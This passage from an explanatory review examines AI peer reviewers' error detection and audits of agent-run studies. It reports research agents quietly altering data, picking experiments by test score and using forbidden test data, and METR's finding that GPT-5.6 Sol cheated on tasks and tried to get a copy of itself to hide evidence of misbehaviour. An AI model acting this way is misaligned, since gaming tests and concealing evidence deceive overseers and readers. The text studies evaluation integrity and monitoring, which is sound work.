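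Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

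Of the committee members who answered, 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Almost as many, 47%, agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey is much weaker evidence about error detection than the benchmark is. Answering was voluntary, and the committee alone had more than 28,000 members, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also rated how accurate a review seemed, and nobody checked whether the errors it identified were real.

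### Flaws that the text gives away

Gaming mostly affects how a study is run and which of its results are reported, so errors in experimental design matter more here than slips in algebra. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, from June 2026, gives a separate figure for design errors. The team tested its strongest models on 24 papers, three from each of eight fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the University of Chicago, where most of the paper's authors also work. OpenAIReview reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims.

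The table compares this combination with GPT-5.5 on a single prompt and with Reviewer3, a commercial product.

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental flaw | 67% | 85% | 35% |
| False claim | 67% | 83% | 28% |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Altered symbol or number in an equation | 46% | 47% | 19% |
| All | 60% | 72% | 27% |

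The detection rate for experimental flaws was 85% (95% confidence interval 77% to 92%). These flaws included p-hacking, a form of gaming through post-hoc selection, but also reversed cause and effect and misread results, so the rate for p-hacking alone may differ.

The planted p-hacking was also unusually easy to see. In the team's example, the authors write that they repeated an experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices) and "report the run with the strongest performance". A reviewer who knows why this is wrong can object from that sentence alone, but real authors who select their best run can leave the sentence out.

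The benchmark's design excluded selection that leaves no trace in the paper, as in the best-of-twenty example, so none of the reported rates apply to that kind of selection. A language model screened every planted error, and the team kept an error only if the rest of the paper contradicted it or the altered passage alone revealed it. This rule is sensible for a benchmark because it ensures that a reviewer could in principle find each error.

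Results also varied widely by field. The best system caught 92% of the errors in econometrics papers but only 46% of those in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. These figures are rough because each field had only three papers.

### Missing information

Some of the errors Litvak planted consist only of missing text. He started from a list of 62 kinds of error in psychology papers and planted ten errors in each of ten papers. He then gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model judged whether any comment matched a planted error, and he checked a few of its decisions. The table shows seven of the eleven configurations he lists.

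| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments per paper | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 51 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 70 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 31 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 23 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 20 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 13 | subscription |

With only 100 errors, a score of 71 has a margin of error of about nine points, so small differences between systems mean little. Price was a poor guide to performance. Refine.ink cost more than a hundred times as much per paper as GPT-5.5 and caught fewer errors, although it found some that the general-purpose models missed.

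Different models often caught different errors. The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times did not turn up additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. But the eleven configurations made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, but somebody would still have to spend time sorting through them.

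No system caught the remaining seven errors, all of which were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's disclosures about preregistration and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the authors measured many things and reported only those that worked.

Litvak believes a careful reviewer would certainly have asked, but evidence from medical journals suggests that many human reviewers would not. Reviewers in the study by Hopewell and colleagues seldom asked about a missing trial registration.

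All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. How strongly this suggests that omissions are harder to catch depends on how many of the 100 errors were omissions, which he does not report. If omissions were no harder to catch than other errors, the chance that all seven would be omissions is about 0.6% if they made up half of the 100 errors, and about 20% if they made up 80. The list of misses also can't be used to calculate a detection rate for omissions, because the systems may have caught many others.

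AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that Litvak cites, provides some independent support for the idea that models are bad at noticing gaps. Models received an original document and an edited copy and had to name what was missing from the copy. They did badly even with both versions, whereas Litvak's reviewers had only the edited one.

A plausible explanation is that a false statement usually conflicts with something else in the paper or with common knowledge, and a model can notice the conflict. Deleted text creates no conflict, so the reviewer has to know what such a paper should contain to notice that something is missing.

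### Subtle errors and unused tools

Zubeldia and colleagues graded their planted errors by severity. They used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They made three altered copies of each paper, each with one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors.

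| | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A quoted value is off by one standard error | The paper credits a cited work with the wrong method | The paper reverses a cited work's conclusion |
| Numbers | Abstract and main text differ in the second decimal | Two digits have changed places | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | An equation contains the wrong operator | The units on the two sides cannot match |
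| General | A typing error | Methods and results disagree | The abstract contradicts the main text |

The twelve reviewers included three general-purpose models and Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers. Each of these four counted as two reviewers because it was tested with both a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of detailed instructions. Three others were reviewing systems built outside the team, and the last was the team's own system, Skepthical.

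| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
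| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |

Knowing only that an AI reviewed a paper isn't enough to judge how well it was checked for errors. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught about five times as many planted errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most.

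Tools made little difference unless the instructions told the agent to use them. With the short request, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, scored lower than the same model without tools. It read the astrophysics papers and replied without running any code. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 longer programs to check those papers and caught 91% of the numerical errors, the best result of any reviewer in that field. Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.

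Skepthical, by contrast, is designed to always fetch and read the cited papers. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature well. Human reviewers, like Claude Code, tend not to check outside sources. Most of those whom Mathieu and colleagues surveyed had not looked at the trial's public registration.

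Skepthical, the team's own system, did not clearly win overall. Its lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics was statistically significant, but that lead shrank to 1.7 percentage points when GPT-5.5 received a shorter version of the instructions. Skepthical also combines models from three companies and makes more calls to them, so part of its lead may come from pooling their outputs.

Almost every system caught more errors as they became more severe. The three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a similar pattern with 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 AI papers. Their reviewing systems caught fewer contradictions in minor details than in statements close to a paper's main claims.

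Small models trained for reviewing did much worse. OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector missed more than 95% of even the blatant errors, although OpenReviewer was trained on about 79,000 machine-learning reviews. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, got better results with a small model that logs claims to verify and questions to resolve as it reads. It caught 27% of the logical errors planted in another set of papers, compared with 21% for the strongest competitor. Human judges preferred its reviews to every competitor's on three of four quality measures, so a review can read well and still miss most of the errors.

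Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments from their test because these flaws seldom have a clear right answer. Their high detection rates for subtle errors therefore apply to mistakes that a reviewer can locate in the text.

### False alarms

The same reviewers read unaltered copies of the 30 papers. A panel of AI judges, helped by mechanical checks, then sorted their flags into real problems, false alarms and ambiguous cases. Every reviewer except the two small models had a false-alarm share below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of those nine reviewers stayed below 10%, and the other three ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

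Zubeldia and colleagues call these figures false-positive rates, but they measure the share of flags that are wrong. The false-positive rate in the usual sense could be much higher. For example, Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. The panel judged only 3 of them clearly false and classed the other 103 as real problems or as ambiguous.

An editor who rejected every paper with a flag would therefore reject nearly everything, even though few of the flags are wrong. Using the checker in *To Err Is Human* this way would have the same effect, since it found something in 99.2% of published papers. The editor has to decide which flags matter, and AAAI's respondents thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than human reviews did.

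The number of comments an AI reviewer makes does carry some information about a paper's quality. In a test on real conference papers in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on weak papers and 16 on strong ones. In pairs of one weak and one strong paper, the weak one drew more comments 83% of the time. The team judged strength by citations, awards and reviewers' scores, all imperfect measures.

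Mathematical flags deserve less trust than general ones. Across the stronger systems, a panel of other AI systems judged 30% of the mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning to be false, compared with 3% of the general flags. A human checked the scoring for only one paper, and only for planted errors. Bianchi and colleagues used human judgement and measured a precision of 83.2%, which implies that about 17% of flags were wrong. That is worse than most of the AI-judged figures, though the two teams counted different kinds of flag.

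Users of a public version of OpenAIReview voted on 690 of its comments and disliked 283 of them, or 41%. A language model classed 39% of the disliked comments as false alarms and another 17% as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the votes probably overrepresent comments that pleased or annoyed them.

AI reviewers may also flag a problem correctly but not factor it into their verdict. A 2025 study found that they often gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes after raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

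### Why 29% and 71% are not comparable

Untrained *BMJ* reviewers found about 29% of the major errors in their first test paper, and GPT-5.5 caught 71% of the errors in the psychology papers. The two tests used different errors, fields and scoring methods, so these results don't show that the model is more than twice as good a reviewer.

Even a single model's score depends heavily on the test. The table collects GPT-5.5's results from the three most recent benchmarks.

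| Papers | How GPT-5.5 was set up | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fields | Single prompt | 59.8% |
| Eight fields | OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
| Psychology | No reasoning | 66% |
| Psychology | High reasoning | 71% |
| Astrophysics | One sentence | 60.5% |
| Astrophysics | Detailed instructions | 61.3% |
| Machine learning | One sentence | 63.9% |
| Machine learning | Detailed instructions | 81.1% |

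The range would have been even wider if the researchers had not adjusted the difficulty. Litvak made his errors subtler after a first attempt, and Xi and colleagues discarded errors that a model had already found. Human scores also vary with difficulty. Reviewers of the orthopaedic paper, which had subtler errors, found between 8% and 17% of them.

The tasks differed too. A *BMJ* reviewer spent perhaps two or three hours on a paper and could stop after finding enough to reject it. GPT-5.5 made 51 comments per psychology paper. Each was another chance to match a planted error, and wrong comments weren't penalized. A human reviewer who made 51 comments on every paper would probably score higher too.

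The planted errors may also favour the AI reviewers. Language models wrote most of them, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that models may plant the kinds of errors that other models notice easily. Clumsy wording could make some easier to spot. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues had planted and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. Other differences favour the human reviewers, because the *BMJ* errors were major flaws in trial design, while some of the errors given to models were changes in a second decimal place.

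A fair comparison would give human and AI reviewers the same altered papers and the same instructions, and have judges count the errors each review caught without knowing who wrote it. None of the benchmarks described here did this. Without such a comparison, the best guess is that strong models catch more small, checkable mistakes than a human reviewer with a few hours. The 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 published papers support this guess, but they can't show how large the difference is.

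The closest thing to a direct comparison of human and AI reviewers used real papers without planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared the paragraphs that human reviewers and three AI systems criticised in 70 conference papers. On average, the two groups overlapped on about 7 paragraphs per paper, while only the humans raised another 9 points and only the AI systems raised another 15. Humans wrote 80% of the comments about the paper as a whole, including its novelty, and the AI systems wrote 68% of those about experiments. Nobody checked which comments were right, so these figures don't measure how accurate either group was.

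## Agent-run studies audited with and without their logs and code

An agent's run record usually shows which experiments its paper left out. Luo and colleagues first gave two research agents a series of controlled tasks to find out which flaws such agents produce on their own. They then tested how many more flaws a language model finds when it receives the logs and code along with the paper.

### A task that no model could have seen

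The team invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule sorts the rows into two classes. The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares. The agent receives labelled examples and must write a program that predicts the class of new rows.

The team needed a new task because the language models inside research agents have been trained on much of the internet, so a high score on a public dataset might have come from memorized answers. Inventing the task also let the team set the difficulty and mislabel items on purpose, so they knew what score honest work could reach.

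The team tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Agent Laboratory works through a study in order, from literature review to finished report. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones. Both ran on their default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini replaced a discontinued model that The AI Scientist v2 had used to write code. Newer agents with newer models may behave differently.

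### Undisclosed datasets

To check whether the agents peeked at test data, the team mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test items without telling the agents. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on those items, so it could score at most 80% or 70%. An agent that reported a higher score must have used the test labels or changed the data.

Neither system peeked in any of its 20 runs, but both sometimes changed the data. Agent Laboratory once scored 71%, above the possible maximum of 70%, because it had used only part of the dataset. In another run it generated its own dataset and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. The papers from these two runs didn't mention the changes.

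The 71% could be luck. If the agent tested its program on 1,000 of the 10,000 test items, the share of wrong labels in that sample would typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points, and so would the highest possible score.

The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of its 20 runs, and luck can't explain its scores, which were 97% or more in four of those runs and 100% in three. In these runs it had used a subset of the data or generated new data, and its papers did not always disclose this. A reviewer who knew about the wrong labels would recognise 100% as impossible, but anyone else would see only an excellent result. The scores came from experiments the agents actually ran, but those experiments used a different test from the one the team had set.

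Luo and colleagues suspect that the system's internal feedback favours quick, high-scoring solutions and does not enforce the intended procedure. Some later evidence points to similar behaviour. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems in 33 situations designed to elicit misconduct. According to the summary in *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark found that models given infeasible tasks generated synthetic substitutes, sometimes without disclosing them.

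### Choosing datasets and metrics

The team also checked whether the agents chose datasets that would make their results look better. It offered them 20 datasets of graded difficulty under random names, shuffled the list for every run, and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly over five levels of difficulty until the team added a best previous score for each dataset. After that, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, up from 18%. Easy datasets make a paper's scores look higher, although the easy ones here also had higher previous scores to beat.

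To test for metric misuse, the team defined two equally sensible versions of accuracy. The shape-weighted version gives a correct answer one point for each different shape in the row, then divides the points earned by the points available. The colour-weighted version counts colours instead. The team could make either score lower than the other by mislabelling rows with many shapes or rows with many colours. An agent that misused metrics would report only the higher score.

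Agent Laboratory's choice of which metrics to report mostly followed their order in its instructions. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted score first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, although that score was the lower of the two in half of them. When they listed the colour-weighted score first, it reported both scores in 17 runs and only the shape-weighted score in the other three. The shape-weighted score was higher in those three runs, but three are too few to show a preference for higher scores. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both metrics with others, such as training loss, in 16 of its 40 runs. The team found no evidence of deliberate misuse, though a paper that replaces the requested metric without explanation can still mislead its readers.

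### Selecting by test score

The most serious fault was in how the systems choose which experiments to develop and report. Both score finished experiments in a step that has access to the test results.

To see whether test results influence the choice, the team collected 20 projects and took five experiments from each. In the first version, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. In the second, the team reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments in both versions. The team ran each system ten times on each version of each project, for a total of 200 trials per version.

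| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the reversed scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-trained candidate in 49% of the trials, up from none with the original scores. Agent Laboratory still chose the best-trained candidate more often than any other, but only about half as often as before. The two systems may have differed because Agent Laboratory scores each experiment separately, while The AI Scientist v2 compares all five at once.

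Real test scores seldom run exactly opposite to the others, so the 49% does not mean that half of the system's papers would rest on a badly trained model. The 200 trials also come from only 20 projects, so they provide less information than trials from 200 separate projects would. But the shift is far too large to be chance, and a weaker influence could still inflate a reported result. In the invented example of the twenty equally good models, picking the one with the best test score added nearly three percentage points.

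### The audit

Luo and colleagues then built four sets of 200 agent-run projects, one for each flaw, and half of the projects in each set contained the flaw. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the flaw was present in each project, answering yes or no once with the paper alone and once with the paper, logs and code. Both times it also had the task description and a list of signs to look for.

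| Flaw | Detection rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False-positive rate, paper alone | False-positive rate, with logs and code | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% | 49.0% | 73.5% |
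| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. It flagged data leakage more often in the sound projects than in the flawed ones. It flagged post-hoc selection in 32 of the 100 projects that had it and 25 of the 100 that didn't, a difference that chance would often produce. It did slightly better on the choice of datasets, probably because a paper normally names its datasets and the auditor had a list of the alternatives.

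Giving the auditor the logs and code raised the detection rate from 47.0% to 78.3% and lowered the false-positive rate from 44.3% to 30.0%. The fall in false positives rules out the explanation that the auditor simply became more suspicious, as some of the novices with the COBPeer checklist seem to have done. For post-hoc selection, the detection rate doubled while the false-positive rate hardly changed.

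Even with the full record, the auditor missed a third of the projects with post-hoc selection, although their logs contained the experiments that the papers left out. It also wrongly flagged three in ten sound projects. Where fewer than half of all projects are flawed, a larger share of its flags would be wrong than in this study.

The team reports a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for every flaw, but with 200 projects per flaw, the accuracies in the table imply p-values of about 0.002 for the choice of datasets and 0.001 for post-hoc selection. Both differences are still statistically significant after allowing for four comparisons.

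### How far the design explains the gap

Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the agents' own projects, so the team injected them by hand. For leakage, it edited the code to include the test set in the training data, then altered the logs to match. If the team left the paper unchanged, as its description suggests, an auditor with only the paper had no sign of the leak. A real leak would at least have raised the score in the paper, which might make a careful reader suspicious. Evidence written into a log by hand may also be clearer than what an agent would leave.

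The results fit this worry. The logs and code raised accuracy by 34.5 percentage points for data leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, but only by 15.0 for the choice of datasets and 16.5 for post-hoc selection, which these systems do on their own. The smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much the logs and code help an auditor of this strength.

The auditor also knew which flaw to look for, and the team had tuned its instructions on a separate set of projects. An ordinary reviewer with access to the logs would have to think of the flaw first, so 78.3% is probably higher than the same model would achieve in general reviewing.

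Other features of the test may have made the auditor look worse than it was. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, inexpensive model even in 2025. The 30% false-positive rate is accurate only if the projects people labelled as sound really were sound, which is hard to judge when the projects come from systems that select by test score. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, read every flag his auditor raised on supposedly clean reports and datasets, and found that some described real defects he had introduced by accident.

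The wording of the instructions also affects false alarms considerably. Dong asked a model to audit programs that each performed one step of a larger scientific problem. Over eight readings, it flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones, partly because it objected that a single step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong reworded the task around the single step, the model flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones.

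The experiment can't separate the value of the logs from the value of the code, because the auditor received either both or neither. Luo and colleagues argue that logs expose selective reporting and that code exposes leakage. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since a log can list every experiment and the code shows how the program split the data.

### Stronger auditors in 2026

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *DiscoveryAgent*, which introduces a research agent of that name and a model that audits its records. They took 50 claims from the agent's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They did the same with claims from two other agents, Kosmos and a general coding agent, then asked a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify the false claims.

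The team measured success by F1, which combines the detection rate d and the precision p as 2dp / (d + p) and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so a score of 0.268 means that the auditor flagged very few claims. If at least half of its flags were correct, it caught fewer than a fifth of the false claims. For the other two agents, it scored 0.135 and 0.315 with the report alone.

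These results suggest that the 2025 auditor's weakness does not explain why it failed when given only the paper, since a much stronger model also did no better than chance when it could not see the evidence. But low scores were almost inevitable in this condition, which the team included only as a control, because the team had replaced true results with false ones that could look just as plausible. The near-perfect score with the record also came from an easier task than the one Luo and colleagues set, because the auditor had to compare stated claims with the record rather than work out what a paper had left out.

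Siow and colleagues tested an automated auditor on flaws that agents had produced themselves. They recruited 17 AI researchers to mark violations of research integrity in 60 agent runs, which averaged about 800 steps. The violations ranged from invented citations to tuning on test data. The auditor uses one model to read a run in pieces and a second to check each suspected violation and look for any the first missed. It found 83.3% of the violations that the experts had marked, and 87.1% of its findings matched one of theirs.

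Without the second search, the system found only 38.9% of the violations. The detection rate fell by 29 points when a lower-tier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the checker. Siow and colleagues measured how well an auditor can do with the full record, but they did not test the system on the write-ups alone, so we can't tell how much the record contributed.

They then ran the system on 300 more runs by newer agents and found violations in 299 of them. This figure depends on a broad definition of a violation. Misleading reporting and exaggerated contributions, which reviewers also often complain about in human papers, made up 58% of the findings.

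On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the team left the test files within the agents' reach but told the agents not to use them to develop their methods. The system flagged the agent for exploiting test cases or gaming the evaluator in 88% of those runs. No one checked these particular findings by hand, but they make it unsafe to assume that newer agents don't look at test data just because the two systems from 2025 did not.

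Queen and colleagues found a confirmed case in their own work. During a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, their agent downloaded held-out test data, although they had told it not to. Their auditor traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round of research in which it had happened. The team restored an earlier state of the project, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. They also excluded another agent, Kosmos, from the same comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

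### Evidence that stayed hidden in the record

The auditors in the DiscoveryAgent experiment still missed some false claims when the evidence was in the record. In one report, the team had changed the reported share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary in the record pointed to another file that contained the true figure. In another report, the team had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion, the evidence for which was spread over several experiments.

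The missing warning is the case in this experiment most like the invented agent's omission, because in both someone has to combine separate log entries to see that the reported score is too good. Queen and colleagues conclude that a record also has to make the relevant evidence easy to find. Their own system organises its records for this purpose, and they have an interest in showing that it outperforms the alternatives, so the comparison between agents needs independent confirmation.

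People face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a small experiment, the team inserted misrepresentations into a paper about one of the agent's projects and gave eight people an hour to find them. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the research record and an AI auditor they could question about it.

| | Paper and code | With the record and an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
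| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people with only the paper and code found one inserted error in total, so publishing the code is not much of a safeguard if reviewers have an hour to read tens of thousands of lines. With four people in each group, the size of the difference between groups is very uncertain, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of the record from that of the AI auditor. Some of the reported problems that matched no inserted error may also have been real.

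A record can also contain the same error as the report. Dong compared a simple program, which checks whether each number in a report matches its source, with a model that reads the material. The program caught all 49 reports that disagreed with the results file or the run log, but none of the 25 whose false result also appeared in both the file and the log. The model flagged 23 of those 25, though Dong judged its reason sound in only 21. The study is by one independent researcher and uses a small set of constructed cases, but it shows why agreement between a paper and its record is weak evidence that the result is right. *Anaesthesia* has the same problem with patient spreadsheets, which a trial's authors prepare themselves.

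Keeping good records does not by itself make an agent's claims accurate. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. When the team audited the system's output in three research areas, 3.6% to 16.7% of the links they checked still failed. Three other systems did worse in every comparison.

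### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 270-hour estimate

A June 2026 measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how much can depend on whether someone examines the record. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task it predicts the model will complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs.

METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, which is much the same as gaming. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

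The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Someone who saw only which attempts had passed would have estimated more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure, and excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

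METR could separate the cheating attempts from the others because it had run the tasks itself and could see what the model did in each one. OpenAI also gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. METR's post does not describe step by step how it identified the cheating in these runs, but METR routinely uses automated monitors to detect cheating. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions that it had improved them.

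A year earlier, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described its language-model monitor as crude and explained that it can be difficult to decide what counts as cheating. In one programming task, a model often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR still counted this as cheating.

Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on how accurately the monitors detected cheating. It is too high if they missed some cheating, because METR counted those attempts as successes, and too low if they flagged legitimate solutions. METR gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for its monitors, so the confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the observed rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

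METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

Run records can be incomplete, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acted as it did. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, partly because OpenAI had avoided training the model on its chain of thought in ways that would encourage it to hide its intentions. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade the monitors.

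## Agent-written papers judged by human experts

Human reviewers have judged only a few papers by research agents in tests documented in detail. In the best-known test, the developers of The AI Scientist v2 submitted three of its papers to a 2025 ICLR workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. When the developers examined that paper's code, they found that the training and test data overlapped, a flaw the reviewers had not raised.

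### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workshop received 43 submissions, including the agent's three. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. The scores below come from *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*, a page by Sakana AI, the company that led the project.

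| Topic | Scores, out of 10 | Reviewers' complaints | Problems the developers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help networks handle new sums | 6, 7, 6 | Weak justification, narrow experiments | Training and test data overlapped |
| Recognising crop pests in photographs | 3, 7, 4 | Unclear experiments, no test in real fields | No model trained on several datasets, as the paper implied |
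| Effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | Missing references, unreadable figures | One reported experiment never took place |

The first paper's average score of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it after review, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a peer-reviewed account of the project in *Nature*, that the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted it. They add that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

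Yamada and colleagues also did some of the selecting. They picked three of about 40 ideas the agent proposed, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea without editing the text or code. They wanted to know whether the system could produce one paper that passes review, not how often it would do so. The accepted paper was therefore selected from many attempts, as the team disclosed.

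### What the developers found in the code

The accepted paper added a training penalty for large changes in a network's internal representation from one symbol to the next, and tested whether this helped the network handle new combinations of familiar symbols. The network had to work out sums such as 3 + 5. The penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse, a result that fit the workshop's focus on negative results.

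The code built each arithmetic problem from two numbers between 1 and 9 and an operator. Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times, with addition and multiplication, and found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. This overlap is data leakage, and it means a network can do well on the repeated problems by remembering the answers.

The overlap was probably much worse than that. With nine possible values for each of the two numbers and a choice of two operators, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions. The chance that a given expression appears at least once in 1,000 random training examples is 1 − (161/162)^1,000, or about 99.8%, so nearly every test item would have been in the training data. Counting repeated test items only once would give the 57%, since 200 random test items contain about 115 different expressions, and 115 is 57% of 200.

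If so, the paper hardly tested new combinations, and its negative result is weak evidence about whether the penalty helps with them. The team wrote that the overlap could significantly affect the reliability of the results, but still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop.

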